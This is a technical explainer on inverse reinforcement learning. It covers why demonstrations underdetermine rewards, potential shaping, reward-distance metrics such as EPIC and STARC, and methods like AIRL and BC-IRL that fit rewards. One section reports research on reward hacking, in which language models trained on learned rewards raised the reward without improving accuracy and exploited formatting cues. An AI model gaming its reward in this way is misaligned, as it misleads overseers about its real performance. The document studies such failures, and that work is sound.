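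The distinction matters a great deal if the reward is supposed to represent someone's values. Poor guidance is an engineering problem that extra training can overcome, but if the reward has the wrong optimum, extra training makes the behaviour worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a possible example of a wrong optimum. New policies trained on its corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for much longer than during the repair. Reporting scores at several lengths of training would show whether more training improves or worsens performance.

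The obstacle task gives BC-IRL much weaker support. With 100 demonstrations of 50 steps, all starting in one corner, new policies trained on its reward averaged 0.79 ± 0.65 from new starts, which is indistinguishable from the 0.83 ± 0.01 for exact MaxEnt. BC-IRL's own policy had reached 0.08 during fitting, but new policies trained on its reward from the original starts did worse, averaging 0.62.

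### A robot arm and a three-fingered hand

A stronger result comes from a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints, which must bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. Szot and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20-centimetre cube, then drew targets from larger cubes. The table shows how often the arm succeeded. "Reward" means a new policy trained on the frozen reward, and "policy" means the old policy with no further training.

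| Side of the target cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

In the largest cube, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward did no better than AIRL's original policy, even though the new one had trained for a million steps in that setting and the original had not trained there at all. This is the paper's best evidence that a maximum-entropy reward can be little more than a copy of the demonstrated behaviour.

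The middle row, however, strongly suggests that the reward had done more than memorise the demonstrated paths. Seven-eighths of the 40-centimetre cube lies outside the original one, yet policies trained on AIRL's reward still succeeded 94 percent of the time, far more often than copying did. The reward seems to have worked some way beyond the demonstrations but not across the largest cube, where the original takes up only about 5 percent of the volume.

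Removing the original region from the test hardly changed the results in the hardest setting, where the success rates were 78 percent for BC-IRL's reward and 34 percent for AIRL's. These figures are all averages over three runs, and BC-IRL's 76 percent has a standard deviation of 16 points. The results also depend on the training procedure. In one of the easy settings, new policies trained on AIRL's reward reached 100 percent success in one set of runs, but fine-tuning AIRL's existing policy on the same reward gave 5 percent.

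Szot and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, which is the most useful experiment for separating overfitting from ambiguity. In the hardest setting, AIRL's reward led to success 42 percent of the time with 5 demonstrations, 48 percent with 25, 40 percent with 50 and 38 percent with 100. (Their main comparison gives 34 percent with 100.) Using twenty times as many demonstrations did not help, as it should have if the failure came from chance features of a small sample. This is presumably because every demonstration came from the same small cube.

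So "overfitting", in the strict sense of an error that shrinks with more data of the same kind, seems the wrong word for most of this failure. It fits slightly better in the 40-centimetre cube, where AIRL went from 84 percent with 5 demonstrations to 93 percent with 100. In the largest cube, the demonstrations don't determine the reward over most of the space, so the result depends on how each method extends the reward to the rest. BC-IRL did this better here, which counts in favour of its method but doesn't mean the demonstrations contained the missing information.

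The last task used TriFinger, a simulated three-fingered hand, with a single demonstration. Each finger had to reach its own target, and the new starting positions varied around the demonstrated one. From these new positions, the fingers ended about 0.006 from their targets with BC-IRL's reward and about 0.012 with AIRL's. But AIRL was already behind in the original setting, at 0.007 against 0.002, and neither method did worse as the starting positions spread further out. The experiment therefore shows that BC-IRL is more accurate on this task but provides little evidence about transfer.

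### Later tests: many rewards fail without any change of setting

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found a broader version of the same problem, though they did not test BC-IRL. They used a common adversarial method to fit rewards to 100 demonstrations for simulated walking and hopping robots, then trained new policies on the finished rewards with the same robots. The new policies for a four-legged robot ended with a negative score on the true task, and those for the other robots stopped improving well short of the demonstrator's performance.

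Their explanation concerns the learner and has little to do with the demonstrations. Early MaxEnt methods solved the whole planning problem again after each change to the reward, in effect retraining the policy from scratch each time. Newer methods save computing time by improving the policy only slightly between updates. The discriminator then receives only the states that the current policy visits, and can lose what it learned about earlier, clumsier behaviour. A new policy needs guidance on that behaviour when it starts training.

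Sapora and colleagues tested this by occasionally restarting the learner during fitting. With five learners in parallel, the correlation between the fitted reward and the true one rose from 0.14 to 0.63. Training the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from a record of all the learner's past behaviour raised it to 0.43 by itself. The full set of changes gave 0.67. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, at about −0.02. The demonstrations did not change in any of these tests, so much of the original failure must have come from the other half of the gradient, the sampled behaviour that stands in for Z.

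Once the rewards had been improved enough to train a policy, they also transferred to new conditions, where they did better than behavioural cloning. In one test the robot took a random action 5 percent of the time, and in a harder one Sapora and colleagues changed the lengths of its limbs and the range of its joints.

McKinney and colleagues found similar failures in rewards learned from comparisons, where a labeller says which of two clips of behaviour is better. In a simulated running task, they gave the policy that produced the clips more training between rounds of labelling. That policy improved, but new policies trained on the finished reward got worse. They hypothesize that nearly all the clips now showed good running, so the reward overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. In a small two-room world, a single reward network sometimes assigned spurious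 high values in the room that the first policy rarely visited. Averaging five networks removed the failures. These rewards did not come from MaxEnt IRL, so its objective can't fully explain why rewards fail away from the data.

McKinney and colleagues also report a more favourable result from the f-IRL paper, in which new agents trained on f-IRL's rewards matched the demonstrator. This agrees with f-IRL's 0.08 on the original starts in the point-mass task and doesn't contradict its failure on new starts.

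A learned reward may also transfer to some changes but not others. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) learned rewards for general habits, such as moving at a suitable speed, from demonstrations with five different targets. The rewards carried over to new targets in the same task but not to new tasks. Every agent had a 100 percent success rate at its task, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

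### Checking a reward without training a policy

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on the quality of the training as well as the quality of the reward. Plotting the reward takes little compute. Plots are very informative for tasks on a two-dimensional plane, where Szot and colleagues could see at once that AIRL's reward formed an X and BC-IRL's formed a bowl centred on the goal. But a reward for a seven-jointed arm can't be plotted in full, and plots can mislead even in small worlds because rewards that look quite different can be equivalent.

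The main reason is potential shaping, which adds to the reward a term that depends on the change in some function of the state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is high near Anna's office. Each step towards the office earns a bonus, and each step away incurs a penalty. Over a long walk, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for an amount that depends only on where she started. The best policy therefore stays the same, even though a map of the reward looks very different.

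Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping changes the first term and the averages by opposite amounts, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

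In the maze, a reward learned from comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on it did well both before and after the wall moved. AIRL's reward had a distance of 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.35 with the true reward. A version of AIRL that scores actions as well as states learned a reward with a distance of 0.78, which means it was negatively correlated with the true one. EPIC distance correctly predicted which rewards would fail, and computing it didn't require training a policy on any of them.

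EPIC comes with a guarantee as well. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, its loss on the true task is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the chosen transitions under-represent the ones that the optimal policies use. The guarantee holds in new environments too, but it is loose. If the true reward is +1 on half the transitions and −1 on the rest, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound says nothing useful unless D is below 1/(8K). K is never less than 1.

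The choice of transitions matters even more. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except that a spot far from the goal has a higher reward than the goal. Policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on AIRL's reward. But its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on random ones. The distance was large, at 0.40, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An analyst who measures the distance only along demonstrated paths can therefore get a nearly perfect score for a reward that trains bad policies. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the approach to data that cover few of the possible transitions.

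Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC, which also ignores differences between rewards that average out over chance outcomes. If the gates at the level crossing are down one morning in five, a reward of +1 when they are up and −4 when they are down averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 either way. The two rewards then rank all policies identically, and STARC treats them as equal. If the council changed how often the gates are down, the rewards would no longer be equivalent. Because STARC depends on the dynamics, anyone interested in transfer should compute it with the dynamics of the new environment.

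For environments with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such guarantee when the loss is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD (an earlier successor to EPIC) and 0.778 for EPIC.

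Estimates are much rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates therefore put the three rewards in the right order, but a single estimate was not very informative by itself.

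All these distances require a reference reward to compare with the learned one. In a benchmark, that is the true reward, but for a person's values the true reward isn't available. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This could help find errors peculiar to one method. It is much less convincing as a check for ambiguity, because when the data fit several rewards, methods with similar assumptions may choose the same wrong one.

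### When the learned reward rises and accuracy does not

Treating a steady rise in the learned reward during training as a good sign is risky when the true reward is unavailable, and work on language models shows why. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to worked solutions of maths, medical and general science questions. They trained a classifier to tell good reasoning from bad and used its output as the reward for training a language model.

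In some runs the learned reward went up while accuracy on held-out questions did not, a pattern called reward–task decoupling. It was more common when the classifier scored every token (roughly every word) than when it scored only the end of a solution. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 38.4 percent of school maths problems right when every token was scored, 85.8 percent when only the end was scored, and 70.1 percent when it was just fine-tuned on the demonstrations. But another model, Qwen3-4B, reached 89.6 percent with every token scored.

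The classifier's accuracy wasn't a reliable warning either. In adversarial training, a fall towards 50 percent normally means that the learner has become hard to distinguish from the demonstrator, but here accuracy could also fall without the answers improving.

A classifier can use style to tell demonstrations from the model's own solutions. When Fanconi and colleagues labelled all demonstrations as good and all of the model's solutions as bad, a smaller model's reward had a correlation of 0.28 with correct formatting and only 0.18 with correct answers. They then counted the model's solutions as good when the final answer matched the demonstration's, and added demonstrations with deliberate errors as bad examples. The correlation with correct answers rose to 0.54, and the correlation with formatting fell to 0.11.

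Even the reward behind the 38.4 percent result raised accuracy to 55.7 percent when it was used to pick the best of the model's 16 solutions to each problem. Rewards trained on one set of questions also helped to choose between answers to the others, in all 18 combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tried. But picking from existing answers is a much easier test than training, because the model cannot search for answers that exploit the reward's mistakes, so a reward that passes may still fail when a new policy trains on it.

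Fanconi and colleagues could see the decoupling because the questions had known answers, which an analyst fitting a reward to Anna's walks would not have. The researchers also used correct answers on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep, so even the reported scores benefited from information that the learned reward did not provide.

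## Finding what the demonstrations cannot settle

If the analyst could record Anna's walks for ever, sampling error would disappear. The records would show exactly how often she takes each street from each corner, and how often the gates are down on Station Road. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated this ideal case. They built a random world with ten states and five actions and computed the soft-optimal policy for a known reward. They gave their fitting program the policy itself instead of a sample of behaviour, so more data could not have helped. From six random starting points, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

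### What behaviour reveals

In the soft-optimal model, the probability of an action depends on Q, which is the action's reward plus the value of everything that follows. Comparing two actions in the same state gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Anna turns left at the church nine times in ten. If her only alternative is to turn right, turning left is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more to her in the long run. But that number doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the street she turns into and how much from where it leads.

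A count of the unknowns shows the size of the gap. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. In the simulated world, that meant 40 numbers for 50 rewards, leaving ten free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that these can take any values at all. Pick any function v of the state, and the reward

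r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes the observed policy soft-optimal, with v as its value function. Every reward that fits the policy has this form.

The ambiguity is even wider if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that constant rewards and rescaled copies of the true reward then fit the behaviour too. Soft optimality rules these out, because a constant reward predicts random behaviour and doubling every reward predicts that Anna will choose more consistently. But the scale is determined only because the analyst has fixed the temperature, which is the weight on the bonus for randomness. Doubling both the temperature and the rewards leaves her policy unchanged.

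### Why equivalent rewards part ways

The free function v is a case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. If Φ is zero wherever a walk ends, the added terms over a whole walk come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

which depends only on the starting corner. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP, and so under any dynamics.

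That seems to suggest that shaped rewards should transfer perfectly well. They do, as long as the added term depends on the corner where Anna actually arrives. But a reward for states and actions has no place for the next state. The term γΦ(s′) enters only as an average over the *old* dynamics:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Suppose the footbridge leads to a corner with a high Φ. Then r′ contains a bonus for stepping onto the footbridge, and the lower reward on the far side cancels it. If the council reroutes the footbridge, the bonus stays, but Anna no longer arrives at the corner that cancelled it. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards that predict identical behaviour under one set of dynamics can predict different behaviour under another.

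Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that soft-optimal behaviour then leaves the reward undetermined in a second way, besides shaping. Any change that preserves each action's average reward over its possible outcomes also preserves the policy. At the level crossing, the rewards of +1 for open gates and −4 for closed ones average 0, so any other pair with that average, such as 0 and 0 or −0.5 and +2, would produce the same policy. If the gates started to stay down half the time, +1 and −4 would average −1.5, while −0.5 and +2 would average +0.75. Multiplying either pair by a constant would leave its original average at 0 but could give any average at the new frequency.

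Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Whatever average rewards we choose for all the states and actions whose dynamics change, some reward function fits the original behaviour exactly and has those averages under the new dynamics. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the second freedom disappears but shaping remains.

Trajectories also do not determine the reward of any place Anna cannot reach. The soft-optimal model gives every available action some probability, so unlimited data would include walks through the streets behind the railway station. That is little help if, under the model, the chance of such a walk is one morning in a million. A perfectly optimal walker might never go there, and the rewards there could then vary greatly without affecting her behaviour.

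### A reward that fits any behaviour

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which leaves

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

This reward fits any policy that gives every action some probability. The exponentials of the rewards in each state are just the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. With nothing to look forward to, the agent chooses each turn for its own sake, and it takes each turn exactly as often as Anna does. Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator". It equals the true reward with all of the future folded in:

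log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

It contains no information about Anna's goals beyond what is in her policy, and it doesn't distinguish a street she likes from one that leads somewhere she likes.

In a small example, a walker at a junction can turn right to G, which is worth 1, or left to D, which is worth 0, and the walk then ends. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the soft-optimal policy turns right with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. The log-policy reward is therefore log 0.731 = −0.313 for turning right and log 0.269 = −1.313 for turning left, with no reward for being at G or D. The difference between the two turns is still 1, so the learned reward reproduces the behaviour.

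If we swap the streets, so that right leads to D and left to G, the walker under the true reward turns left with probability 0.731 and reaches G as often as before. Under the learned reward, the walker still turns right with probability 0.731, as a cloned policy would, and reaches G only 26.9 percent of the time.

The log-policy reward is one of infinitely many that fit this junction. Shaping can move any amount of reward from G to the right turn, or the other way:

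| Reward for turning right | Reward for being at G | Reaches G before the swap | Reaches G after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | −2 | 73.1% | 0.7% |

Turning left and being at D are worth 0 in every row. The fourth row predicts the same behaviour as the log-policy reward, because the two differ by the same constant on both turns. All the rows fit walks through the original junction equally well, however many we observe, but their predictions after the swap cover almost every possibility.

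None of this matters if the junction stays as it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the stronger result that the log-policy reward correctly measures how much better one policy is than another, for any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. An analyst who only wants to rank policies for the original town can therefore stop at behavioural cloning. The exact reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself, for example to read a person's values from it.

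### Assumptions that single out one reward

To choose among the rows, the analyst has to add something that the walks don't contain. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as the policy leaves undetermined. The anchor is usually an option such as doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe an application to serialised fiction in which a reader can always stop reading, and stopping is worth zero from then on.

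Suppose the analyst assigns zero reward to turning left at the junction and to standing still at G or D. The only reward that fits is then the fourth row, 1 for turning right and 0 for being at G. But the walker likes being at G, so the assumption about standing still is false, and after the swap most walkers following this reward go to the wrong place. The analyst cannot detect the error from the fit, because every policy that uses all its actions has some reward that satisfies the anchor assumption, so no behaviour in a single environment can contradict it. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

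An analyst may also know an average more reliably than the reward of any one action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that fixing the average reward in each state, over some chosen mix of actions, is enough to identify the reward from demonstrations. In medicine, for example, the analyst could measure that average from records of patients' outcomes under standard care, instead of guessing it. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as reward.

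A second assumption is that the reward depends only on where Anna is, not on which action she takes. At the junction, this rules out any difference in reward between the two turns themselves, which leaves only the second row. Its predictions after the swap are correct because the example put the reward on the destination. If Anna instead enjoyed turning right, the original walks would look the same, but the fourth row would be correct and the state-only reward would make wrong predictions after the swap.

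Unlike the anchor assumption, this one can be contradicted by the data. Cao and colleagues give a set of equations that has a solution exactly when some state-only reward fits the policy. In their world of ten states and five actions, that would be 40 equations in 10 unknowns, which would have no solution for most policies. The junction is too small for this test because it gives only one equation, so any policy passes. In a larger world, passing the test shows that some state-only reward fits the policy, but Anna may still care about her actions.

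Even a state-only reward can remain ambiguous. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if, from some common state, one action can lead to the first and another to the second. With deterministic dynamics, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The same holds for random dynamics if the actions in each state are varied enough.

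A regular street grid fails this condition. If the corners are coloured black and white like a chessboard, every block takes Anna from one colour to the other, so the corners she can choose between at each step are always the same colour. Adding c to the reward of every black corner and subtracting c/γ from every white one has no effect on her behaviour. If the council opened a diagonal path between two black corners, the original and altered rewards would predict different walks. Letting her stand still at a single corner would fix the problem, because she could then choose between staying on one colour and moving to the other.

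The third kind of assumption restricts the form of the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features. Shaping adds one free number per state, and a reward with few weights usually can't express most of these changes. The Pittsburgh taxi model had 22 weights and could express very few of the rewards that shaping allows. But in Anna's part of town, even a reward with just two weights, on minutes and trees, is still ambiguous.

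Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, where each time step adds its own free values. They look for a reward that fits the demonstrations with the fewest changes or the fewest features. Preferring simplicity is often sensible, but it selects the simplest explanation of Anna's walks even if her reasons were not simple. If the analyst leaves out a feature she cares about, the weights on related features will absorb some of its effect. The analyst may at least notice a bad restriction because the reward fits her walks poorly, whereas an anchor assumption never worsens the fit.

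All of these assumptions also take the discount factor as known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested the case where it is unknown. In a toy world with two demonstrators who shared a reward but discounted the future differently, for every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, some reward reproduced both policies. About 40 percent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. An analyst who guesses wrong about how far ahead people plan can therefore find a reward that fits their behaviour perfectly but generalises badly.

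### When a deadline helps

Demonstrations with a fixed deadline can determine the reward without anchors or a state-only restriction. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers a soft-optimal demonstrator who acts for a known number of steps in a deterministic world. Under the exponential formula, each route's probability determines its total reward up to a constant, and that total is the sum of the rewards along the route. With enough sufficiently different routes of the same length, the analyst can solve the resulting system of equations for the individual rewards.

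This is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which concerns a demonstrator with no deadline and a fixed policy. Under a deadline, Anna would choose differently with three steps left than with thirty, even though her reward stayed the same. Those changes in behaviour provide extra information about her reward.

Whether there are enough different routes depends on the shape of the world. Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for every state–action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every point can reach every other and the deadline is far enough away, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic. A graph is aperiodic when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. In the chessboard town every round trip has an even number of steps, so the behaviour again does not determine the reward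 up to a constant. Adding one place to stand still creates a round trip of length 1, which makes the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences should build a maze where the mouse can stay put.

The reward is harder to identify when the dynamics are random. Kim and colleagues describe a world where the next state is random and the agent's actions don't affect it. A reward with a bonus of 10 in one state then predicts the same behaviour as a constant reward, because the agent can't do anything to reach the bonus. Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to random dynamics, but only when the actions have sufficiently varied effects and the analyst knows the reward at the end. Like the original, their version requires a reward that doesn't change over time. These theorems offer limited help in Anna's case, because her walk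 ends when she reaches the office, not after a fixed number of steps.

### Telling sampling error from ambiguity

An analyst with 200 walks can't use theorems about unlimited data to work out why a reward failed. Skalse and colleagues leave finite data as a separate problem for future work, along with demonstrators who don't behave as the model assumes.

A useful test is to fit the reward to larger and larger sets of demonstrations from the same setting and measure transfer each time. If transfer improves, sampling error was at least part of the problem. If it stays poor, the likely cause is ambiguity or a wrong model. When a person's true reward is unknown, the analyst can measure transfer by scoring the predictions against a few walks that were recorded after the change and not used in the fitting.

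At the junction, the estimated probability of turning right has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten recorded walks and about 1.4 with a thousand. After the swap, the state-only reward's predictions improve at the same rate. The log-policy reward's predictions also vary less as walks are added, but they converge to a 26.9 percent probability of reaching G, which is 46 points too low. In many real cases, more demonstrations will improve predictions at first by reducing sampling error, but some error will remain however many are added.

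By this test, sampling error explains little of why AIRL's reward failed with the robot arm in the largest target cube. But a flat curve can mislead. The new policies may be failing because they were poorly trained, so the analyst should rule that out first. The extra demonstrations may also be too few to include a rare but important state, such as Mill Lane.

A different experiment is needed to distinguish ambiguity from a wrong model. The analyst can treat one fitted reward as the truth, compute its exact soft-optimal policy, and fit new rewards to that policy from several random starting points, much as Cao and colleagues did. This removes sampling error and guarantees that the model of behaviour is correct. If the new rewards all reproduce the policy but predict different behaviour in the new setting, the demonstrations are ambiguous about that setting. If the predictions agree, that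 is weaker evidence that the demonstrations are unambiguous, because the fitting method may converge on the same reward every time.

A good fit to the original behaviour can't rule out a wrong model, because a soft-optimal model with a flexible enough reward can fit any policy that gives every action some probability. The same behaviour might come from someone who wants something else and makes systematic mistakes. But if the analyst's assumptions leave only one possible reward, and that reward still predicts badly in the new setting once sampling and training errors are small, at least one of the assumptions is false.

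## Changing the objective that trains the reward

If a fitted reward fails in a new setting, an analyst can change how the program trains it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presented adversarial IRL (AIRL) as a way to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. Szot and colleagues (2023) used AIRL as their main example of a method that overfits, and proposed BC-IRL as the remedy. Both papers report real effects, and the apparent contradiction mostly goes away once it is clear what each method does to the reward.

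### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial training alternates between a policy, called the learner, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given step came from the demonstrator. One round goes like this:

1. The program runs the current policy and records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. It trains the discriminator to separate these steps from the demonstrated ones.
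3. It gives each of the learner's steps the score log D − log(1 − D), which is high when the discriminator classifies the step as a demonstrated one.
4. It improves the policy on these scores and starts the next round.

Suppose Anna turns left at the church nine times in ten, while the learner currently turns left half the time. If both pass the church equally often, the best possible discriminator gives a left turn D = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The table shows how D and the scores change as the learner changes.

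| Learner turns left | D for left | D for right | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The scores push the learner towards Anna's habits, whether it does something more often or less often than she does. Once it matches her, its turns are indistinguishable from hers, so D is one half for both.

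Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this scheme for copying behaviour in 2016, under the name generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The discriminator maximises the following quantity and the learner minimises it:

E[log D(s, a)] over demonstrations + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over the learner's steps − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ is its weight. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Rawat and Rust present GAIL as a relaxation of feature matching. The analyst no longer chooses a list of averages for the learner to match, because the discriminator compares the whole distribution of states and actions.

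GAIL copies well, but its discriminator is a poor reward to keep. Fu and colleagues point out that at the optimum it outputs one half for every state and action, so a new policy trained on it would get the same reward for every turn. Real training stops a little short of the optimum, but the scores then measure only the remaining gap between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's, so they are useless to a different learner. In the last row of the table, for example, a right turn scores better than a left turn only because this learner had been turning right too rarely. So GAIL leaves only a policy to reuse. On Szot and colleagues' robot arm, that policy reached 37 percent of the targets in the largest cube, about as many as a clone did.

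### How AIRL keeps a reward

AIRL gets round the flat discriminator by building the learner's own policy into it:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The probability that the learner takes action a in state s, π(a | s), is already known, so training the discriminator only adjusts f. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still one half everywhere, but this now requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a | s). f therefore settles at the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities instead of becoming constant. For Anna at the church, f is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right.

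With this discriminator, the learner's score simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Over a whole walk, this adds up to the reward f plus a bonus for randomness, which is what a soft-optimal policy maximises. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient is the maximum-entropy gradient, demonstrated minus predicted, as long as the learner is optimal for the current f. The samples for the predicted half come from a mixture of the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour. AIRL therefore changes how the program handles Z but keeps the maximum-entropy objective, which is why Szot and colleagues could treat it as a maximum-entropy method.

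Chelsea Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed putting the policy inside the discriminator, and they applied the idea to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues implemented that version for comparison and found that its discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy little to learn from. AIRL made the method practical by applying it to single steps. On a simulated running robot, the whole-trajectory version scored −671, against 1,840 for AIRL and 1,811 for the demonstrator.

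Unfortunately, a perfectly trained f is a bad reward for transfer. Fu and colleagues identify it as the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. For a soft-optimal demonstrator this equals log π(a | s), the log-policy reward that sends the walker at the junction the wrong way once the streets swap. So unrestricted AIRL, when everything goes well, ends with the logarithm of a cloned policy. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics.

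If the demonstrator never takes some action, that action's log-probability is minus infinity, so f has no finite value to converge to. This is presumably why *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a manual page for the imitation software library, requires a demonstrator whose actions vary at random.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' solution is to split f into two learned functions:

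f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping. During training, h can account for the value of future rewards, leaving g to represent the reward itself. After training, the analyst discards h and keeps g.

To see why this can work, take a world where each action has one certain result and the demonstrator's true reward r depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). If training succeeds, f equals the advantage for every possible step, so

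g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Move everything that depends on s to the left and everything that depends on s′ to the right:

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on which action Anna takes from s, so the right side can't either. V − h therefore has the same value at every corner she can reach in one step from s, which links those corners together. If chains of these links connect all the corners in town, V − h is the same constant everywhere, so h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant.

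Up to a constant, h is 1.31 at the junction, 1 at G and 0 at D, while g can equal the true reward of 1 for being at G. Combining them gives the correct values of −0.31 for turning right and −1.31 for turning left. After the swap, a walker trained on g alone turns left 73.1 percent of the time, which is correct.

Fu and colleagues prove two further results for a true reward that depends only on the state. First, if the dynamics satisfy the linking condition, which they call decomposability, any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's optimal behaviour under those dynamics also gives the right behaviour under all others. Second, a reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend only on the state. They prove the second result with a small world in which two actions swap destinations, much like the junction.

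Fu and colleagues also state the decomposability result for random dynamics, where their claim is too strong. They count two states as linked if some state can lead to both with positive probability, even if the same action leads to either one by chance. But when outcomes are random, behaviour reveals only the *average* value of what follows each action. In Kim and colleagues' world of pure chance, all the states are linked in this sense, yet behaviour can't reveal which of them carry a reward. Cao and colleagues' version of the condition avoids this problem by requiring sufficiently varied actions.

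Even in a deterministic world, the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the true reward does not depend on actions, and the discriminator has reached its optimum at every step the dynamics allow. It does not cover streets that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visited.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random worlds with 16 states and four actions. It recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it learned a shaped reward when the reward could also depend on the action.

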